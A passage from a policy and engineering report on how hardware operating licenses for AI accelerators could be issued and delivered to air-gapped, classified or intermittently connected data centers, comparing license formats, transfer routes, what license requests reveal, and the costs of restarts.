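# Licensing AI chips in air-gapped and disconnected data centers

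## What an operating license does and why disconnection matters

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Governments already restrict where the most capable ones can be sent. Since early 2024, a small group of researchers has proposed a further control, called an operating license, that would keep working after a chip has arrived. The license is a digitally signed message that lets a particular chip work for a set time or amount of use. If it runs out before a new one arrives, the chip stops or slows to a small fraction of its normal speed. An issuing authority, perhaps a national regulator or several governments acting together, decides whether to renew licenses and controls the key used to sign them. Supporters hope that such licenses would make smuggled chips worthless and let governments halt dangerous AI development in an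 emergency.

Licensing works only if each new license can reach the chip. A commercial data center with an internet connection could automate license renewal. An air-gapped site could not, because its computers have no network connection to outside systems. An intermittently connected site has a link, but it is unreliable or works only at some times. In an air-gapped classified cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each chip would repeatedly need a new license of its own, and somebody would have to get it across the boundary. The problem also extends beyond government. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading AI developers want to improve their cybersecurity through measures such as air gaps.

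An operating license is different from an export license, which is a government's legal permission for a company to ship a chip abroad. For example, a US exporter of certain advanced chips to China must certify that total shipments there will not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The chip itself does not check the export license. O'Gara and colleagues call the two kinds of license "unrelated", which is true of the technology, but a policy could link them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested tying the first operating licenses to the terms of an export license, so that a company that broke those terms could lose its operating license as well.

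### The license cycle

CNAS and the research organization RAND both published versions of the idea in January 2024. CNAS sketched a hardened security module on each chip that would block the chip from operating without a current license, and likened the arrangement to the product licenses that unlock commercial software. The RAND report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, divided the mechanism into licenses, meters that track use, and throttling actions that cut performance when no valid license is present. Neither report worked out one specific design in detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, supplied one that existing chips might adopt through new firmware, the software built into the chip. It runs as follows:

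1. The issuing authority writes a small file with three entries: which chip the license is for, how many clock cycles that chip may run, and an ID number for the license itself. It then signs the file.
2. Someone delivers the file to the chip's memory.
3. When the chip starts up, or when its previous license runs out, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the device ID in the file matches its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, and that the amount is reasonable.
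4. The chip records the license ID and adds the amount to its allowance, the time or use it has left.
5. A meter counts the allowance down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, that is just under seven days of continuous running.

The signature in the first step relies on a pair of keys. The authority signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which it can use to confirm that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since, but not to produce a new signature. This suits a disconnected site because the chip can do the check on its own. A careless or dishonest courier could lose or delay a license, but could not forge one or extend its terms. However, anyone who stole the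 private key could sign licenses for any chip that holds the matching public key, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

The device ID prevents one license from running all 10,000 chips in the cluster. The license ID prevents a chip from using the same license twice, but only if the chip keeps a record that its owner cannot edit. The chip must store this record in secure memory, which retains its contents without power and resists rewriting from outside. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough, because an owner could restore an old copy in which the license still counts as unused. One-way fuses on the chip would be safer, though Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be available. If each license uses one bit, weekly licenses over five years would need about 260 bits, so the limited number of fuses may favor fewer, larger licenses.

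A chip without such memory can use a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip generates the nonce and sends it out, and the authority signs a license that works only for that number. An old license no longer works because the number has changed. However, a message must leave the site before a license can enter, and sending data out of a classified cluster may well be harder than bringing it in.

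Attestation may also require messages to leave the site. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, firmware or state. Petrie wants attestations to confirm that a chip can no longer return to older firmware that lacks the license check, and that its owner has used up earlier licenses rather than saving them for when the authority stops signing new ones. An air-gapped site can easily produce these statements, but getting them to the authority is harder.

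Disconnection makes it harder to recover from a power cut. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses whatever remains of its current license when it powers off. A connected data center would fetch replacements. The classified cluster would need 10,000 spare licenses on hand or, under a nonce design, a new exchange with the outside for every chip.

Proposals differ on what should happen at zero. Petrie's chip halts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that RAND's would fall to 1% of its computing performance. For the 10,000-chip cluster, 1% is roughly the raw throughput of 100 chips, which is far too little for normal work but perhaps enough for operators to save data and run diagnostics while they wait for a late delivery. RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocked processor features for paying customers. Intel appears to have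 abandoned the product since, judging by 3DTested's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*. The comparison was always loose because, as CNAS pointed out, designers of commercial chip security do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware.

### Why permission has to run out by itself

An authority cannot rely on an "off" signal to stop chips that otherwise run freely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that the chips an authority would most want to stop may be in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection, where no signal can reliably reach them. Even a connected owner could block the signal. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), which studies ways to slow a chip on command, acknowledges that an adversary may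 try to intercept or block an external trigger.

Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, named after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip works only while it has recently received permission, so it stops if permission stops arriving, and an owner gains nothing by disconnecting it. In the 2025 design, thousands of small circuits called security blocks each hold their own allowance and control an essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the functions they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of a chip like Nvidia's H100. The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, chiefly by a well-funded secret project with hardware expertise and, more ambitiously, by a state.

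The reasoning is sound for stolen chips, but it causes problems for honest sites. If a courier is late, a satellite terminal fails, or a clerk mistypes a device ID, the chip stops just as it would after a deliberate refusal. Petrie lists a worse case, in which an attacker permanently disables the chips by destroying every copy of the signing key. To guard against this, Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

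To the issuing authority, a classified cluster also looks much like a smuggler's warehouse, since both hold powerful chips in a shielded room that the authority cannot contact. Cryptography cannot remove this resemblance, so the authority must rely on inspections, records or trust in the owner to tell them apart. It could give the honest site longer licenses, and the smuggler could not use them because each license is tied to a particular chip or nonce. But those licenses would still work if the site's owner later broke the rules, or if someone carried off the chips together with the unused licenses.

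### What "offline" leaves out

Offline licensing usually means that a chip checks its own operating license without a live connection to the issuer. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, distinguishes two processes. A fast local process measures use and enforces the limit without a network. A slow process, which the paper describes as online, decides whether to grant another license and signs it. An air gap cuts off the slow process but not the fast one, so offline licensing can still be difficult at disconnected sites.

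The design papers have only a few passages on how to work around this disconnection. In Petrie's 2024 proposal for requesting licenses, owners of air-gapped chips would collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator, at the simplest by email or through a web portal. The regulator could also ask about the owner, the purpose and the location. Chip manufacturers might then distribute the signed licenses from their existing servers, but Petrie does not explain how a file would get from such a server to a machine with no network. Even the request is a problem for the classified cluster, because a list of 10,000 device IDs reveals how many chips the site has.

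The 2025 paper comes closer to addressing license delivery, but it treats disconnection as a fault to repair. If someone cut the link between the chips and the authority, Petrie would rely on licenses that last long enough, for example days, to restore contact by another route, with satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices as emergency measures. A few days may be enough to repair a cable, but an air-gapped site would need the emergency measure routinely, and licenses of that length would have to be delivered every few days for as long as the cluster ran.

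Petrie also concedes that the nonces require about 10 kilobytes of output, which may raise fears of leaks, especially at air-gapped data centers. With 128-bit nonces, that is enough for one chip with some 600 security blocks. If so, the 10,000-chip cluster would have to export around 100 megabytes of random numbers at every renewal, and more if each chip had thousands of blocks. This is a serious request to make of a security officer whose job is to stop data from leaving, because random numbers look just like encrypted secrets.

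O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air gaps as an open research question for location checks, in which a chip answers timed signals from servers at known places. Their open questions on licensing concern scale, metering, the size of each license and who should issue it. They add only that hardware mechanisms in general should accommodate air gaps when possible. This doesn't rule out a workable procedure for the classified cluster, but they don't provide one.

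### How close the hardware is

No published deployment has followed the hopeful early estimates. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six. Petrie also thought that chips with common security features, apparently including the H100, could support licensing within a year. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

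In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and placed embedded off-switches under "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari gave remote slowdown or disablement the same technical rating but called it politically "speculative", because many states would not accept a foreign power being able to disable their chips. The only compute licensing Ansari considers deployable today is regulatory reporting, which involves no lock on the chip. Ansari based these ratings on published papers rather than tests, so they would miss unpublished work inside a chip company.

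Ansari rates licensing that builds on the security functions of current commercial chips as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Making it resist a state with physical access to the chips still requires R&D. The weaker version might be enough for a cooperative site, such as a classified cluster licensed by its own government, which would worry less about the owner attacking the chips.

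No licensing prototype seems to have appeared since. The closest engineering work covers only the slowdown. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, and restricted parts of its memory system during language-model workloads. Their selected controls cut performance by up to 80% when an eighth of the restricted resource remained, and needed very little extra circuitry. A single control could therefore slow the chip to about a fifth of its speed, well above RAND's 1%, although some combinations slowed it further. They did not test a license, a usage meter or a physical chip.

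## Surveying the site and what may enter or leave it

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development worldwide, suggests sending operating licenses digitally or on physical media, and claims that licensing can work even at air-gapped sites. Although a license is a small file, this works only if a site's security rules let the media in and, under some designs, let a request out first. An issuing authority would need to know those rules before choosing a license format or delivery route.

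It could start with a site profile, a short record of:

- who owns the chips, who operates them, and who can approve a new flow of data
- who may enter the building, and with what security clearance
- which data may cross in each direction, by what route and how often
- who reviews each transfer, and how long the review takes
- what a stoppage would cost, and how soon it would do serious harm.

This profile is a suggestion and doesn't come from a published licensing design. However, military sites already have to answer most of these questions to get security approval.

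Ownership of a site can be split among several companies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) provides networks and computing for the US military. Its security guide for cloud companies, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center. The requirements apply to all three. DISA first authorizes the cloud service, and then an official on the customer's side accepts the risk of using it for a particular purpose. A license request leaving such a site might need the agreement of both DISA and that official, and it would be better to find this out before the first license expires.

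The harm from a stoppage depends on what the chips are doing. A late license might set back a company's training run by a week, but at a military site it might interrupt intelligence analysis during a crisis. The US government already objects to outsiders having this kind of power. In March 2026 it told a court that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was an "unacceptable risk" to national security because the company could disable or alter its technology in wartime (Frenkel, *U.S. says Anthropic is an 'unacceptable' national security risk*, 2026). Anthropic says it has no "kill switch" for AI in classified settings (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). That dispute is about models, but an operating license for chips is designed to work as a kill switch. A defense ministry would probably accept such a license only if its own government held the signing key.

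### Five kinds of site

**Classified government clusters** are often connected to a network, but not to the internet. The US military's Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) carries information classified up to the Secret level. The Defense Department's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists SIPRNet and a Top Secret data service among the networks a site can connect to. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes the rules for a cloud that handles Secret information. Such a cloud must be a closed environment, on infrastructure separate from the provider's other clouds, and "connected only to SIPRNet".

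Cloud companies use "air-gapped" more loosely. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its Secret Region air-gapped, although customers there can get software from a marketplace that opened with 170 products. AWS also advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, which spans several regions and offers dedicated links to suitable customer networks. Microsoft runs its Secret cloud from three regions more than 500 miles apart, with direct connections to classified networks. These systems may all be cut off from the internet, but a site connected to SIPRNet is not strictly air-gapped.

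The difference matters for licensing because a strictly air-gapped cluster needs a separate crossing for every delivery. If the issuing authority could place licenses on SIPRNet once, the network could carry them to every connected cluster, and only that first crossing would need special handling. The number of chips on classified networks is also likely to grow. In May 2026 the Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Edwards's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for Secret information, and Impact Level 7.

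**Deployed military systems** are harder to describe because their connections can change from day to day. The US Air Force is trying to bring AI to the "tactical edge", close to the fighting, as Collins explained in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (2026). It wants to automate multi-level security, in which one system holds information at several classification levels and shows each user only what they may see. The aim is to keep critical information available to people in the field. A license that expired while enemy jamming blocked the link would work against that aim, so the profile should record the longest plausible loss of contact rather than the average.

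National laboratories may have several kinds of connection on one campus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy models at the US National Laboratories, but that doesn't show how the computers there connect. A laboratory could run an open research machine with an internet link and a classified one a few buildings away. The survey should cover each cluster separately and record whether staff ever move chips between them, since a chip that renewed its license automatically on a connected cluster might have no way to do so on a disconnected one.

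Some companies' isolated clusters hold government secrets, while others might hold only the company's own, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learns in training). The first group includes the Secret-level cloud that AWS launched in June 2026 for industry's classified work (Konkel, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, 2026). Government rules would determine what could enter or leave such clusters. The second group is harder to document, although O'Gara and colleagues noted that many leading developers want air gaps. A company can change its own rules for a cluster in the second group, and a regulator could require it to admit a license file every week, but neither has that power over classified information.

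**Remote sites with weak links** are the least publicly documented of the five groups. Large AI clusters need a lot of electricity, and places that can supply it usually have good communications too, so this group may consist mostly of small installations on ships, at mines or at research stations. The length of outages is likely to matter more than the link's capacity, since even 100 megabytes of nonces from a 10,000-chip cluster would take only about 13 minutes to send at one megabit per second. A remote site with no secrets to protect may need only a satellite connection.

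### Why letting data in differs from letting it out

A security officer who receives a license worries that the file, or the disc or drive carrying it, contains malware that will attack the computers inside. A license is easier to check than most imports because it is short and always has the same few fields. A scanner could reject any file with the wrong length or an unexpected character, and then check the signature on the rest. The strict format is useful even when the sender is trustworthy, because the signature proves only who sent the file. If an attacker had broken into the authority's computers, a properly signed file could still carry malware.

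When reviewing a request, the officer worries that it could carry secrets out of the site. The officer needs to know what every part of the message means and whether an outsider could learn something from it, which a virus scan can't show. A list of device IDs is readable, but nonces aren't. Petrie treats everything outside a chip's security blocks as untrusted, which would include the server that collects the nonces. Someone who controlled that server could replace nonces with stolen data. The chips would reject the resulting licenses, which might alert the operators, but the data would already have left. At 2,000 characters a page, 100 megabytes could hold about 50,000 pages of text.

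One of Petrie's alternative designs, proposed because random number generators are hard to verify, would also make this review easier. It forms each nonce from a fixed block ID and a counter that increases with every license. A reviewer with a list of block IDs and past renewals could work out what each nonce should be and stop anything else. The drawback is that the authority can see from the counter how many licenses the block has used.

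Three kinds of equipment can carry data across the boundary. A data diode is the strictest, because its hardware lets data pass in only one direction. An inward-facing diode could deliver licenses without letting secrets out. It could not carry out a nonce or confirmation that a license had arrived, so the sender might transmit every file several times in case a copy was damaged.

A cross-domain system connects networks with different security levels and controls what passes between them. AWS says it lets organizations with highly sensitive data allow transfers while protecting their security perimeter. Such systems can be expensive to run. AWS's *Sample architectures* promotes its own transfer service, AWS Diode, partly on the grounds that maintaining a private system takes a lot of staff time. Diode was available only to the US government when AWS published *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure*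 (2020), so a private developer would need to check whether this has changed.

The third option is removable media, which military staff still use. DISA announced in June 2025 that it was approved to use a cross-domain system between the unclassified and classified environments where its customers develop software. Before that, staff often had to burn CDs by hand, according to Mohseni in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (2025). Mohseni works for DISA and was advertising the service, but the announcement is good evidence that files already cross this boundary regularly. It doesn't show that license files could use the same system, because they would serve a different purpose and their requests would have to travel in the more sensitive direction.

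Official rules cover all three routes. The Defense Department has a separate instruction on cross-domain policy, 8540.01. DISA's cloud guide also draws on Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under these controls, an organization can restrict or ban particular types of removable media, and must ban portable storage devices that have no identifiable owner. The catalogue also has optional controls for one-way hardware and for human review of transfers. A license courier would therefore need a registered disc or drive of a type that the site accepts. Once finalized, a write-once disc has the advantage that the receiving computer can't copy secrets onto it.

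### What a request gives away

O'Gara and colleagues warn that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and that information about military capabilities is especially sensitive. Even a request without any classified documents could tell the authority, or anyone who stole its records, several things about a site:

- **Chip count.** One device ID per chip gives the total, and a series of requests shows how fast the site is growing.
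- **Model.** Manufacturers' records could link each ID to a type of chip and its buyer. With the chip count, this gives a rough estimate of the site's computing power.
- **Use.** If licenses grant a number of clock cycles, busy chips need renewal sooner. Reports from other meters would reveal more. O'Gara and colleagues list heavy traffic between chips, for example, as a sign of training or running a model across many of them.
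- **Restarts.** Because a restart wipes out the allowance in Petrie's designs, an unexpected batch of requests suggests a power failure, maintenance or a move.
- **Firmware.** The attestations that Petrie wants would include the firmware version, which an attacker could use to find chips with known weaknesses.
- **Location.** A request need not include an address, but a network route, satellite terminal or courier's itinerary might reveal one.

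Hoefer opposes a US bill that would require location tracking for exported chips, arguing in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that such a system could broadcast sensitive locations instead of protecting them. This argument applies less to a license request, which can omit location, but it is still a good reason not to combine licensing with location checks at a secret site.

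Encryption would stop a courier or eavesdropper from reading a request, but the authority could still read it. The site also has to encrypt the request after the security review, because a reviewer can't clear a message that nobody at the site can read. To reveal less to the authority, the site has to send less. O'Gara and colleagues recommend disclosing only narrowly specified data to as few people as possible, and enforcing rules on the chip where that avoids the need for a report. With a fixed-term license, for example, the authority doesn't need to know how heavily the chip was used.

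A site could also request the same number of licenses every time. The classified cluster might request 12,000 on the same day each month, however many chips were running. This would hide its exact chip count, breakdowns and small expansions. Sending requests only on schedule would also hide restarts, although a chip that lost its allowance would have to wait for the next request. But the authority could no longer see that chips had disappeared, and it would be signing 2,000 licenses it couldn't account for. If those licenses worked on real chips, the site could run 2,000 more than it had declared. To prevent this, the extra licenses would have to name dummy devices, which an authority with access to manufacturers' records could identify.

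Pseudonymous IDs would let the authority sign licenses without learning each chip's model or buyer. A manufacturer could store a random-looking name in each chip's secure memory and withhold from the authority the list that matches names to device IDs. The authority would still see the number of names, and if the names never changed, it could follow each chip's renewals for years. Using a new name for every request would prevent this tracking, but it would also prevent the authority from noticing that a chip had collected two licenses or been reported stolen.

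The third possibility is a cleared intermediary, a person or office with permission to see the site's secrets. The intermediary would check the full request and pass on only pseudonyms, or a statement that the site was entitled to a certain number of licenses. Licenses could come back through the intermediary's office, which would hide the site's location as well. This conceals more than the other methods, but the authority has to trust the intermediary about nearly everything. A national regulator might trust a cleared office in its own country's defense ministry. An international authority would have more reason for doubt, because the intermediary would probably work for the government whose chips it was checking, so the authority might insist on some form of inspection.

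### The running example

The classified cluster profiled below is hypothetical. Every entry is an assumption chosen to make the later comparisons concrete.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 accelerators in one government-owned cluster |
| Network | No connection to any outside system, including SIPRNet |
| Inbound transfers | Once a month, after a malware check |
| Outbound transfers | Only after a reviewer has cleared them for secrets |
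| Return journey | Five days from submitting a request for review to loading the license, including both checks |

A routine request has to start at least five days before the monthly inbound transfer. Suppose the license design requires a fresh nonce after every restart, and a power failure stops all 10,000 chips. If the site can arrange a special delivery, the chips sit idle for five days, a loss of 1.2 million accelerator-hours. If it can't, and the failure comes just too late for the next monthly transfer, they sit idle for almost 35 days, a loss of about 8.4 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the losses are about $2.4 million and $17 million. Most of the longer delay comes from the monthly schedule, so permission for emergency transfers would save far more time than a faster courier.

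## Choosing a license format that can cross the boundary

The longest stoppage in the example above, almost 35 days, depends on the assumption that the site uses challenge-response licenses. With this format, every restarted chip must send a fresh nonce out of the site before the authority signs its license. A pre-issued license could avoid this because the authority signs it in advance, without hearing from the chip, so the file only has to travel into the site.

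*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has chips periodically "check in" for an extension, either digitally or through "human-mediated workflows", and treats this as compatible with an air gap. It does not make clear whether the chip must produce the check-in message. An owner could check in by sending the chip's device ID, which never changes and is easy to review. But if the chip must produce the message, the security officer has to review new data at every renewal.

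### Signing licenses in advance

Petrie's 2024 design uses numbered licenses, which the authority can sign in advance. At the classified cluster, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The site sends the authority a list of its 10,000 device IDs, after a security review.
2. The authority signs several licenses for each chip, numbered in sequence.
3. A courier brings the files in. The site stores them on the chips or on a relay server, an on-site machine that passes licenses to chips but can't sign new ones.
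4. When a chip's allowance runs out, the chip checks the next license, records its number and carries on.

Only the first step sends anything out, and the site repeats it only when its chips change. Petrie leaves the number of licenses per chip to the authority, which would have to weigh the burden of frequent renewals against its ability to halt the chips in an emergency. The spare files need little protection, because a copied license still works only once and on one chip. But technicians have to load them in order, because a chip accepts only a license numbered higher than the last one it used. If a technician loads license 12 before license 11, the chip can no longer use license 11.

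If a chip fails and the site replaces it with a spare, the spare can't use the failed chip's licenses. The original list should therefore include the site's spares, although the authority would then be signing licenses for chips that aren't supposed to be running.

The main drawback of pre-issued licenses for the authority is that it knows how many it has signed but not how many the chips have used. Petrie recommends attestations of use, but requiring them would bring back the regular outbound message that pre-issued licenses otherwise avoid.

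### Signing licenses on request

In the main design in Petrie's 2025 paper, every security block generates its own random nonce, so one chip needs thousands of signed licenses at each renewal. Each license must go to the block that generated its nonce, and that block checks the license against a public key built into its wiring.

A block doesn't have to remember which licenses it has used, because a new nonce is very unlikely to match a previously approved license. Petrie puts the chance at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, even after five years of twice-daily licenses for a million chips. The block also stores no secret, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds only a public key.

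However, a block with no secret can't sign its nonce, so the authority can't tell from the nonce alone which chip produced it. An owner could submit nonces from undeclared chips held elsewhere. The authority could limit the damage by signing no more nonces than the declared chips need. To check that the nonces came from those chips, it would also need an attestation from each chip, signed with a key stored outside the block.

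Petrie's 2024 fallback for chips without secure memory is simpler, because each chip sends only one request when it boots. The authority can sign the request immediately if it has already approved the chip.

Customers of commercial software already make such exchanges by hand. Fully offline customers of Cisco, a network equipment maker, copy and paste codes between a device and the company's website to check licenses in and out, according to its *Smart Licensing Security White Paper*. For more than about 30 devices, Cisco recommends an on-site license server instead. The classified cluster has more than 300 times that many chips, so its staff would need to automate everything on their side of the boundary, whichever format they used.

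Some request-based designs need a live connection. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI chip with its own 5G radio, which repeatedly proves its location to an outside verifier. Each successful exchange gives the chip a short lease, and the chip halts if the lease runs out before the next success. The team has simulated the radio timing but not built the chip. If an exchange fails, a chip in its permitted location loses at most one lease period of operation, which is a small loss if another attempt follows quickly. But the chip is designed to halt if the radio link is cut, so an air-gapped site couldn't use it. The proposal also requires a licensed carrier or another outside company to run a 5G cell at each site, which a classified facility would be unlikely to allow.

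### What a power cut does

A chip loses its remaining allowance in a power cut under both of Petrie's designs, but recovery is much easier under the 2024 design. As soon as the chip boots, it looks for an unused license in its own storage, where Petrie would ideally keep several, so a chip with a spare can resume work without outside help. If the power fails at a random point in a license worth 6.8 days, the chip loses 3.4 days of permission on average. A site with spares loses hardly any computing time, but it will need its next delivery sooner.

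In the main 2025 design, the site can't keep spares, so a power cut would cause the wait of at least five days calculated earlier. The chips would probably have to stay powered during that wait, because a second power cut would presumably erase the new nonces and restart it.

Backup power could protect the site from grid failures, but chips also lose power a few at a time, when a server breaks or a technician replaces a part. Suppose each chip runs for an average of 100 days before restarting. If the site could start a five-day round trip on any day, about 480 of the 10,000 chips would be waiting for a license at any moment. With monthly deliveries, the average wait would be 20 days, and about 1,700 chips would be idle. The restart rate is only an assumption, but at that rate, ordinary repairs could lose the site more computing time than an occasional blackout.

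Under either design, routine renewals don't have to interrupt work. In the 2025 design, a license adds to the allowance a block already has, so the site can send its requests while the chips are still running.

Better memory could also preserve the allowance across restarts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a usage counter could copy its value to flash memory every hour, with a capacitor to power one last save when the supply fails. Without the capacitor, a chip that saved hourly could add an hour to its recorded use at each boot, so the owner would lose at most an hour of allowance per restart instead of several days. The memory would have to resist tampering, because an owner who restored an earlier value would get the used time back. Adding it to thousands of separate blocks would also be harder than adding it once per chip. Alternatively, an on-site machine could sign replacement licenses,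 but the site would then have to protect a signing key.

### Using a counter instead of a random number

The alternative block described earlier, which forms its nonces from a block ID and a counter, might combine the advantages of both formats. Because these nonces are predictable, the authority could in principle sign licenses for the block's next ten nonces in advance. This is an inference from the design, not something Petrie proposes. If this worked, a site could load one license after a power cut and keep the other nine. Loading mistakes would also do less harm than with the 2024 licenses. If someone loaded license 12 before license 11, the block would reject it, but both would still work when loaded in the right order.

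Rajaraman and colleagues also use a counter that increases with each exchange to block replayed messages, so their chip doesn't need a random number generator for this. Their system depends on a live link, so it is evidence for using counters but not for signing in advance.

The counter needs permanent memory. Each license uses one antifuse, a component that can change state only once. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licenses for five years. Weekly licenses would use about 260, leaving more than 1,700 for restarts. But a chip with 10,000 such blocks would need 20 million antifuses. Writing to them also requires a high-voltage source outside the block, which Petrie warns an attacker might disable. If a block failed to record a license, it might accept that license again, so the block should probably confirm that the antifuse has changed before adding to its allowance.

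Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block on the same chip, so that a single flaw wouldn't unlock all of them. This could be a problem for a disconnected site. The chip needs all its essential circuits to compute correctly, so if even a small share of blocks used random nonces, the whole chip would have to wait for a round trip. A chip intended for air-gapped sites might have to use predictable nonces in every block.

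One of the other blocks would also limit the number of restarts. It shares a 10,000-bit secret with the authority instead of using cryptography. A random nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid license must contain them. Each license reveals more of the secret to anyone who keeps a copy. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses over five years, after which an attacker might know half the secret. Monthly renewals would use 60 of the 100, leaving enough for eight restarts a year.

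### How much data has to move

The table below estimates the data needed to renew all 10,000 chips once. It assumes 200 bytes for each complete numbered license, each request from a chip, and each reply. For designs with security blocks, it counts 16 bytes per nonce and assumes 64 bytes per signature.

| Format | Data out | Data in |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-issued license per chip | None | 2 MB |
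| One random request per chip | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| 1,000 random nonces per chip | 160 MB | 640 MB |
| 10,000 random nonces per chip | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 10,000 predictable nonces per chip, signed in advance | None | 6.4 GB |

The 1.6 GB figure is larger than the earlier estimate of 100 MB because it assumes 10,000 blocks per chip rather than about 600.

The largest transfer in the table would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Over a link of one megabit per second, the nonces would take about 3.6 hours to send and the licenses about 14 hours to return. The authority would need just under three hours to produce the 100 million signatures, assuming a rate of 10,000 a second. Petrie wants some blocks to use signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and these are usually longer. At an assumed 2,500 bytes each, a full set would come to 250 GB, which would be inconvenient to send by satellite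 but manageable for a courier.

Getting permission to send the nonces out will probably be much harder than moving them. The amount of data still matters to a reviewer, because 1.6 GB of nonces could hide about 800,000 pages of leaked text. If each chip sent only one 16-byte nonce, the unreadable part of the request would shrink to 160 KB, or about 80 pages. A reviewer might still refuse the request, but approving it would be much less risky.

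A site could get this smaller request by choosing chips that check licenses in one place. Ansari compares Petrie's scattered blocks with a design that puts enforcement in a single processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. That risk may be acceptable for a classified cluster licensed by its own government.

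### How many licenses a chip can record

Pre-issued licenses avoid the outbound review but need secure memory. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest counting license activations with one-way fuses, but a chip eventually runs out of them. If each license uses one fuse bit, the number of spare bits sets the chip's maximum working life, shown here for Petrie's 6.8-day sample license and a longer one:

| Spare fuse bits | With 6.8-day licenses | With 30-day licenses |
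|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 days | 300 days |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 25 years |

These figures assume continuous use and no restarts. With 100 bits, a chip would run out of weekly licenses in less than two years, which is too short for most buyers of expensive chips. A 30-day license would need an allowance of about 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles but would otherwise be the same.

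Each restart uses another license and its bit. Over five years, 30-day licenses would need about 61 of the 100 bits for routine renewals, leaving 39 for restarts, or nearly eight a year for each chip. If the fuses record only a count, skipping a license also wastes a bit, because a chip that goes from license 10 straight to license 12 has to use two bits.

A chip with no bits left couldn't safely accept another numbered license. It might switch to Petrie's fallback of sending a request at each boot, but an air-gapped site would then need a round trip after every restart. The owner should ask the manufacturer how many spare bits a chip has before agreeing to a license length. Petrie couldn't tell from public documents how much secure memory the H100 has left.

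An existing cluster has fewer options. The security blocks have to be part of the chip's original design, so a site could get them only by installing new chips. Petrie hoped that a firmware update could add numbered licenses to chips already sold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), however, argues that offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware and that nobody can add it later unless the chips already have certain firmware. If that's right, some sites would have to replace their chips before they could use either format.

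Numbered licenses look like the best choice for the classified cluster if the chips have around 100 spare bits and the authority accepts less information about their use. A remote site with no secrets and a fairly reliable satellite link could use random nonces, since it could send new requests within hours of a restart. The counter-based format might eventually suit the classified cluster better, but it needs new chips, and nobody seems to have tested signing its licenses in advance.

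| Format | Direction of travel | After a restart | Memory needed | What the authority knows about current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered licenses (Petrie, 2024) | In only, after the first list of device IDs | Loses the unused allowance, then loads a stored spare | Secure record of used licenses, perhaps one fuse bit each | How many licenses it has signed, but not how many chips have used, unless attestations leave the site |
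| One request per boot (Petrie, 2024) | Out, then in | Waits for a round trip | No lasting record of used licenses | When each chip last asked for a license |
| Random nonces (Petrie, 2025) | Out, then in | Waits for a round trip | No lasting record of used licenses | How many nonces the site has submitted, but not which chips produced them, unless attestations come too |
| Counter-based nonces (Petrie, 2025), with advance signing as an inference | Possibly in only, once the authority knows the block IDs and counts | Loses the unused allowance, then might load a stored spare | One antifuse bit per license in every block | The count in the latest request, and nothing newer while the site uses licenses signed in advance |

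## Carrying licenses by hand

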